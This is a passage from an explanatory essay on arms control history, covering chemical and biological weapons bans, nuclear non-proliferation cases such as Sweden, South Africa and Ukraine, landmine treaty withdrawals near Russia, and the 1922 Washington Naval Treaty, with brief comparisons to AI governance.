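A new member must first declare any chemical weapons it has, the plants that made them, and any factories that handle certain chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Inspectors check the declaration against what they find on site. They then continuously monitor the destruction of the weapons, and they keep visiting commercial plants to check that nobody is secretly making warfare agents there. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* puts the number of inspectors at about 180.

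The Chemical Weapons Convention's most powerful tool on paper is the challenge inspection, which a government can demand at short notice if it suspects another of hiding something. According to the American Chemical Society, the inspection can take place anywhere in the suspect's territory. By 2021 no member had ever asked for one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return.

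The destruction of declared stocks went much better, though slowly. The United States and Russia missed the final deadline of 2012. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, a rocket filled with sarin, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpile remained. It had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997. Eight states had declared stockpiles, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

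States paid billions of dollars to destroy these weapons, even though they had real military uses. However, the destruction figures cover only the stockpiles that governments declared, and a murder takes only a tiny amount. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced their finding that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), any poison used this way would count as a chemical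 weapon, whether natural or synthetic.

### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. The United States threatened air strikes, and under American and Russian pressure President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and agreed to hand over its weapons. Ships and trucks removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. After a plant in Texas treated the last cylinders, the OPCW announced that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*.

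Assad had not declared everything. His government named 26 locations, but the OPCW has reason to suspect about 100 more, according to Newsday. His forces also went on using gas. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts that UN and OPCW investigators found that Assad's forces had attacked with sarin and with chlorine barrel bombs, which Syria and Russia denied. In January 2026 the OPCW attributed another attack to them, finding that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. It was the seventh incident that the OPCW team responsible for identifying attackers had investigated.

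Inspectors had noticed gaps in Syria's declaration as early as 2014, so verification did give a warning. But they had no way to make Assad co-operate. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes the period as 11 years of obstruction. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before, but it made little difference.

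Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In January 2026 a team travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. By March the inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 problems they had found in Syria's declarations since 2014.

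On 24 November, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions in Syria in May 2026, including 42 aerial bombs, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July. In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November, a team identified more equipment that it believes Syria used to make or use chemical weapons. Syria's disaster minister also announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*.

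### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS, a form of tear gas, but forbids its use as a method of warfare. The gas can drive soldiers out of a trench and expose them to bullets and shells. According to Western intelligence findings reported by Reuters, Russian troops use CS against Ukrainians for this purpose.

Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals. Troops needed medical attention in about 3,000 of them, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The most detailed evidence concerns one trench in September 2024. Ukrainian investigators collected samples after a drone dropped a grenade there, and they found on a pro-Russian Telegram channel a video of a grenade falling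 on Ukrainian troops. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed that the samples contained CS, a type of tear gas.

Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026) reports that officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop on 25 November 2026. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW said the Ukrainian report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel. The laboratory results answer part of this objection because they don't depend on the video. But they identify only the chemical, not who dropped it, so the case against Russia in this incident still rests on the Ukrainian investigation.

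The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, which the Kremlin denies. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that CS was in use in Ukraine, and by March 2026 it had confirmed CS in battlefield samples several times in its reports on three visits there. It can't formally name a culprit, because its members have given it a mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria and would have to decide separately to create one for any other country. It also can't start an investigation on its own initiative. In March 2026 it had serious allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, but no government had sent it a sufficiently substantiated request to act.

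In Ukraine, the ban on tear gas has failed where trench warfare made the gas useful again. Neither side appears to have used nerve agents such as sarin, which are much deadlier, on the battlefield, so the ban on the deadliest weapons has held there so far.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both countries had advanced programmes by then. The American programme had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway in Utah.

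President Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the chemical and biological weapons programme in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of it. The Vietnam War had already made these weapons unpopular. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers. The president's science advisers recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent him studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use. Laird wanted to keep only research for defence and against technological surprise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep more, but even they thought only one of the army's toxins was worth developing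 further.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up every form of biological warfare and confine itself to defensive research. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things make. The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax.

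Nixon gave up biological weapons when the US programme had just come to fruition after 25 years of effort, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people across a very large area. But it was hard to find a use for the weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they can't stop an attack already under way, and their effect depends on the weather. As a threat against cities, they added little to a nuclear arsenal that was faster and more certain. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody used germs against it.

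Nixon's advisers also thought the United States would be safer if nobody had germ weapons. These weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, so a poor country might use them to threaten a superpower, and by developing them the United States was showing other countries how to make them. Nixon enjoyed the politics too, and the next day he had Kissinger brief White House staff on achievements that he thought his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have managed.

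Even Nixon's own government did not fully comply with the order. A Senate investigation found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small secret stock, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus.

### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons, but it provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member, then including the Soviet Union, has a veto.

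The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine industry. Some estimates put the whole programme's peak workforce as high as 60,000. Its scientists worked on smallpox, plague and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could reportedly have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. That potential output was about three thousand times the amount of anthrax that the United States had destroyed.

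Wampler suggests that Soviet suspicion of the United States was probably one important motive. American generals had talked openly about germ warfare against the Soviet Union, defensive research is hard to tell from offensive research, and the CIA had kept its stock. This explanation is plausible, and verification is supposed to reduce such suspicion. However, the CIA's stock became public after Biopreparat was founded, so the discovery can only have strengthened a suspicion that Soviet leaders already had. The stock also seems too small, at a few hundred grams of bacteria, to explain why the Soviet Union built an industry.

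The programme came close to exposure in April 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the city, and some respected scientists, including Meselson, found the official story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that found nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

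Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the West in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued after the treaty, and ordered it to end. Russia also agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s before the experts had reached the main military laboratories.

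### A treaty still without inspectors

After these revelations, the convention's members spent years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and inspections. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. American officials doubted that it could detect violations and worried that it would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

The first doubt is serious because a country can grow a biological arsenal from a vial, in the same fermenters that make vaccines, whereas a chemical arsenal fit for war weighs many tonnes. Inspectors might find nothing at a site that could start making weapons a few weeks later. But Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people in very large buildings, and a right to visit those buildings would at least have made the deception harder.

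Members returned to the subject in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including its verification. They hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but had not agreed on verification by then. The next review conference is due by 2027. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system for verification.

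Without inspectors, compliance findings are mostly one government's claims about another. The United States has for several years assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which both deny. Russia has accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine, and in November 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Most governments didn't believe the charge, but there was no standing team of inspectors to settle it.

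### What made it possible to stop first

When Nixon renounced germ weapons, he kept chemical ones for retaliation and promised that the United States would not use lethal gas first. Soviet troops in Europe had equipment for fighting in gas, and if they attacked with it, NATO's soldiers would have to fight in masks and heavy suits. Replying with gas would force the attackers to do the same, whereas replying with a nuclear weapon might start a much larger war. In December 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told his colleagues to stop treating chemical and biological weapons as one subject, because they differed in their value as deterrents and in how a country might retaliate with them.

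The United States could stop making biological weapons unilaterally because it already had a better way to deter a biological attack. It had no such substitute for chemical weapons on the battlefield, so it waited for a treaty that bound the other side and allowed inspections.

Nuclear weapons made it safe for a state to renounce biological weapons unilaterally, but they were not enough to make it do so. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal as large as America's, yet it kept its biological weapons. This did surprisingly little harm to American security, given that the United States had misjudged the size of the Soviet programme for well over a decade. The same mistake could have been disastrous if biological weapons had been able to decide a war against a nuclear power.

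## Why have most states that could build nuclear weapons not done so?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for restraint because they are far more useful to a state than chemical or biological weapons. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned reporters that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. At the time there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. There are now nine, with the addition of China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (which has never admitted having nuclear weapons). No state has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006.

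Kennedy added "unless we are successful", so the gap between the twenty nuclear states he warned of and today's nine doesn't measure what policy achieved. But many more than nine countries have had the means. Japan, Germany and Canada, for example, have had the scientists and the industry for decades. The dozens of programmes that Maas counted suggest that many countries were interested too. Some of those programmes never got past studies, though, and abandoning a study is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a bomb.

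### The plan for nobody to have the bomb

The first proposal, made in March 1946 by an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, would have applied to every country. An international authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee doubted inspectors could reliably catch a country using its own plants for weapons, so it wanted no country to have such plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

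The two sides disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

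*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. That suspicion was reasonable, because even if the United States had scrapped every bomb, its engineers would still have known how to make more, while Soviet engineers would have had to stop before they learned. A fairer plan might also have failed, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had little reason to trust Washington. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

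Boudreaux and colleagues think a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping others from getting the bomb. By then, neither superpower was offering to give up its own weapons.

### Protection by an ally

Scharre and Lamberth regard a weapon's military value as the main influence on whether states will limit it, yet they count nuclear non-proliferation among the most successful limits. Alliances help explain this success despite the military value of nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so a bomb of their own would add less to their security than it would to an unprotected country's. Barnett and colleagues argue that states built nuclear weapons because nothing else serves the same purpose, but an ally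 that trusts the American promise can rely on American weapons for much of that purpose.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a state needs both a motive and an opportunity to build the bomb. A well-protected state lacks the motive, and a weak state without protection risks being attacked before it can finish the bomb.

Protection also gives the protector leverage. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s because he doubted the Americans after they withdrew a division of troops. Washington then threatened the alliance. Park still depended on the Americans too much to defy them, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.

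### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Members can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003.

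The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Each member declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check these accounts against their own measurements at each site. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to notice a diversion early enough for other governments to respond. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that agree to it.

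A treaty like this can work even on governments that don't care about disarmament. If a country wants the bomb mainly because its neighbour might get one, reliable evidence that the neighbour is holding back removes its main reason to build one. This is the assurance game again, and inspectors provide some of the assurance.

### Control of materials

A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion, and raising that share to about 90 per cent takes a large plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium requires a reactor and another plant to separate it from the spent fuel. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Governments can therefore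 focus on tracking a few materials and machines. According to Hatz's review, some researchers want to track advanced AI chips in a similar way for this reason.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment. These controls are more likely to delay a determined buyer than to stop one. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

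Supplier states also make exceptions for friendly countries. In August 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress an agreement that would open the way for Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium. The New York Times columnist W. J. Hennigan, in an article excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026), expects Egypt, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates to ask for the same terms.

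### Threats and sanctions

Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) argues that the threat of American sanctions deters many countries from building nuclear weapons. Countries that depend heavily on American trade or protection can foresee the penalty, so they mostly don't start a programme, or they stop when the United States threatens them. The United States therefore ends up imposing sanctions mainly on the countries least likely to care. Miller thinks this is why sanctions look ineffective in cases like Pakistan and North Korea, neither of which gave in. The argument is persuasive, but deterrence is hard to measure because a government that never started a programme may not have wanted one.

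Force has had mixed results. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Saddam Hussein responded by putting far more people and money into a secret programme. Only the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

### Politics at home, and norms

Other scholars explain this restraint by what leaders want. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen finds that governments which stake their survival on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid the bomb, because it would scare off customers and lenders. Inward-looking regimes have less trade and investment to lose. Jacques Hymans stresses personality, arguing that few leaders ever want the bomb and that those who do usually combine intense fear of an enemy with great pride in their nation.

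Norms affect whether nuclear weapons raise or lower a country's standing. Scott Sagan contrasts France, whose leaders in 1960 saw the bomb as the mark of a great power, with Ukraine in the 1990s, whose leaders could expect it to associate their country with pariah states. Maria Rost Rublee also gives norms a large role in explaining nuclear restraint. Norms are the hardest of these influences to test, because the states that honour them most are often safe, rich and allied to the United States, which could also explain their restraint.

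Most countries that gave up or never built nuclear weapons had several of these reasons. Sweden, South Africa and Ukraine are useful cases because at least one of the usual reasons was absent in each.

### Sweden: giving up by putting off

Sweden, a neutral country close to the Soviet Union, began nuclear weapons research in 1945. It planned reactors that would run on its own natural uranium, so that no foreign supplier could forbid it to make plutonium. In 1954 the head of its armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons.

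Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build nuclear weapons, and their women's organisation led the opposition. Prime Minister Tage Erlander avoided a decision. His government funded research into protection against nuclear attack, from which Swedish scientists also learned a good deal about making a bomb.

Sweden's case for the bomb weakened over time. Officers realised that it would take money from aircraft and ships. Many Swedes came to think that it would make their country a target. American reactors and fuel, which came with inspections, were cheaper than Swedish ones. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research over the next few years.

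Sweden is the best evidence that a capable country can stop pursuing nuclear weapons without a formal ally to protect it or sanctions to pressure it, and that delay can turn into abandonment. But Sweden had no finished weapon to give up, and none of its Nordic neighbours was building one. It may also have had unofficial protection, since American planners expected to help it against a Soviet attack, though historians disagree about how far Swedish leaders relied on this.

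### South Africa: dismantling finished bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government had six bombs by the end of the 1980s and was working on a seventh. It feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola, where Cuba eventually had about 50,000 troops, and international isolation over apartheid left it without a reliable ally. It planned to reveal the bombs in a crisis so that Western governments would step in to prevent their use.

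By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, Cuba had agreed to leave Angola and the Cold War was ending. He ordered the bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but he did not tell the public about the programme until 1993. Inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

The inspectors' work suggests that outsiders can check a country's past production if the country co-operates fully, which matters for any future disarmament. De Klerk gave up the bombs because the threat that had justified them was gone and he wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Critics also suspect that his government didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to govern next. The case therefore doesn't show whether a government would disarm while it still felt threatened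 and expected to stay in power. South Africa also kept the enriched uranium from the bombs, under inspection.

### Ukraine: warheads without the codes

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers, and a few thousand shorter-range weapons that went to Russia within months. This was nominally the world's third-largest arsenal, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukrainian troops guarded the weapons, and Ukrainian engineers might eventually have bypassed the codes, but the country had no plant for making or rebuilding warheads, which need regular maintenance.

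In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day attack it. But Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and Washington and Moscow were pressing the country to disarm. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine also received reactor fuel, debt relief and money to dismantle the weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

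Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a promise offers little protection when nobody has to enforce it. The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine "assurances", a word the Americans had chosen carefully to avoid committing themselves to fight. But Ukraine would have needed years of expensive work, while isolated from the West, to turn the warheads it gave up into a working deterrent, and Russia might have attacked before it finished. Nobody knows whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the later war or started an earlier one.

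Other governments may not care about the launch codes. They can see that a country gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for promises and that one of the countries that made those promises invaded it.

### The powers that kept theirs

None of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up the bomb. The United States and Russia have made deep cuts to their arsenals since the 1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads, but they still own most of the roughly 12,000 that remain. Most nuclear restraint has therefore come from other countries, under pressure from powers that kept their own weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the non-proliferation regime as collusion between the superpowers, which co-operated to keep their allies and clients from getting the bomb even while competing over nearly everything else.

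This arrangement was much easier to reach than the Baruch Plan because it required so little of the most powerful states. It is good evidence that leading states can slow the spread of a dangerous technology, but it gives no reason to expect them to forgo one themselves. A separate objection to the comparison with AI, which Hatz finds many critics making, is that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.

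New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without such a limit for the first time in decades. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *How the American "best" became the enemy of the good* (2026).

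Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation, but their declaration included no reductions or timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). China has always refused three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up," Trump said at the start of the meeting (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

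### The treaty in 2026

Members of the NPT review the treaty about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important reason was a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, which the American delegation insisted on keeping. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over a single regional issue, according to Goodman (2026) in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that six months later the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and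 peaceful uses.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure to agree on a final document disastrous. That may overstate the harm, since the treaty's obligations don't depend on such a document and no new nuclear state appeared after the first two failures. The attacks on Iran may do more damage. The attackers had a real complaint, since the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. But a government comparing Iran with North Korea, which left the treaty and built the bomb, might well conclude that North Korea had chosen better.

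Countries that object to this arrangement have their own treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for everyone. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its first review conference was due to run from 30 November to 4 December 2026 (Asagiri, 2026, *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*).

### Allies who doubt the promise

Some countries under American protection are now openly discussing alternatives. In August 2026, Poland's deputy defence minister said the country wanted a part in NATO's nuclear deterrence but no warheads on its soil. An aide to President Karol Nawrocki criticised this and said Poland should host them (Notes From Poland, *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons*, 2026). Nawrocki has not ruled out a Polish weapons programme (Jack, *Poland rules out hosting nuclear weapons*, 2026), and his predecessor, Andrzej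 Duda, told Euronews (2026) that he would like Poland to have the bomb. The government has kept to the cheaper option of seeking more protection from others. In October, its defence minister said Poland planned to join the American nuclear-sharing programme and develop its talks with France, Kommersant reported.

Support is higher in South Korea, where 65 per cent of respondents to a Gallup Korea poll that August wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons and 30 per cent were opposed. The Carnegie Endowment newsletter notes that Trump had just ordered a sudden cut in joint military exercises, but polls had found similar majorities for years, so the cut can't explain most of the support.

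The people closest to the decision are more cautious. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed officials, parliamentarians, academics and executives in South Korea and Japan. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 per cent of the Japanese were opposed or unsure. They answered before the exercises were cut, and some may have changed their minds since. The survey also found that support in either country could rise quickly if the other went first. The think tank's experts said this could have a bigger effect than having fewer American troops in the region.

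## What happens to weapons limits when a threat returns?

Governments find it easiest to give up a weapon when they don't expect to need it. In the 1990s, when few European governments expected to fight a land war, most gave up anti-personnel mines, which explode when somebody steps on them or touches a tripwire. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours have taken back the right to use these mines.

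### The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines harm civilians as well as soldiers, and they may stay dangerous for decades after a war. When UN talks in 1996 produced only modest restrictions, Canada invited the governments that wanted a full ban to write one without waiting for the rest. On 3 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in March 1999. Members promise not to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and to destroy their stocks within four years. Mines that only a vehicle can set off remain legal. The treaty has no inspectors, but members must report on their stocks every year. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly review by the campaign behind the treaty, members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

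The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions followed the same pattern. A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode effectively become landmines. More than 100 countries have joined this ban.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have joined neither treaty. President Bill Clinton championed a mine ban early on, but the United States stayed out because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. It still followed much of the ban for decades. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States made no new mines, used the prohibited kind only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets American commanders use mines anywhere in the world, as long as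 the mines are designed to stop working after a time.

### The withdrawals on Russia's border

In March 2025, six months after giving notice, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty banning cluster munitions. Its government argued that Lithuania shouldn't deny itself a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the treaty.

The same month, ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the mine ban too, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five countries gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gives 20 February 2026 as the date for Poland's.

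The five governments cited regional security. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of occupied Ukraine, where they did much to stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. The Baltic states are small and have little ground to give up while they wait for allies, and minefields are a cheap way to slow an invader. At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged these fears. Others denied that any military use of mines could justify the harm to civilians.

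A member at war can't withdraw from the mine ban. This rule is meant to keep the ban in force when it matters most, but it also means that a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, was too late to withdraw, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", but they had no way to enforce this. Ukraine had already missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its old stocks of mines, and ICBL-CMC found growing signs in 2024 and 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using mines.

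Finland, Lithuania and Poland all planned to start making mines after leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Finland plans the largest order known so far. In October 2026 its armed forces said they intended to buy a million anti-personnel mines from Finnish manufacturers, according to Cedar News' *Suomija įsigis milijoną priešpėstinių minų* (2026), which relays a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Finland had destroyed about that many after it joined the treaty in 2012. Finnish leaders say the new mines will stay in storage in peacetime. Overton (2026) warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase will endanger civilians and weaken the protections the ban gave them.

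Defenders of the ban can reply that most members have stayed. It still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined while the five were leaving, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). No country outside Russia's neighbourhood has withdrawn.

That total is a poor measure of how well the ban withstands pressure, because most members don't border a hostile great power. At the start of 2025, eight members bordered Russia by land. Five of them have left, Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, and Belarus is Russia's ally. Norway, which has a short Arctic border with Russia, is the only one of the eight that fears Russia and still fully accepts the ban.

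Destroying stockpiles probably still limits countries after they leave the ban, at least for a while. Finland can't lay a million mines this winter, because it first has to buy them. Ninety-four countries have destroyed their stockpiles, so a war in any of them would begin with fewer mines. The ban has done much less for people in countries that never joined it. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which haven't joined.

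### The Washington Naval Treaty

Unlike the mine ban, which left out the strongest military powers, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound the world's five largest navies, and it worked for more than a decade. Britain, the United States and Japan had been planning fleets of enormous battleships that none of them could comfortably afford, and Scharre and Lamberth consider avoiding a costly race a primary motive for the treaty.

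The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start one for ten years. The navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which its planners thought was enough to beat a fleet that had just crossed the Pacific. It settled for 60 per cent, and in return the Americans and British promised not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

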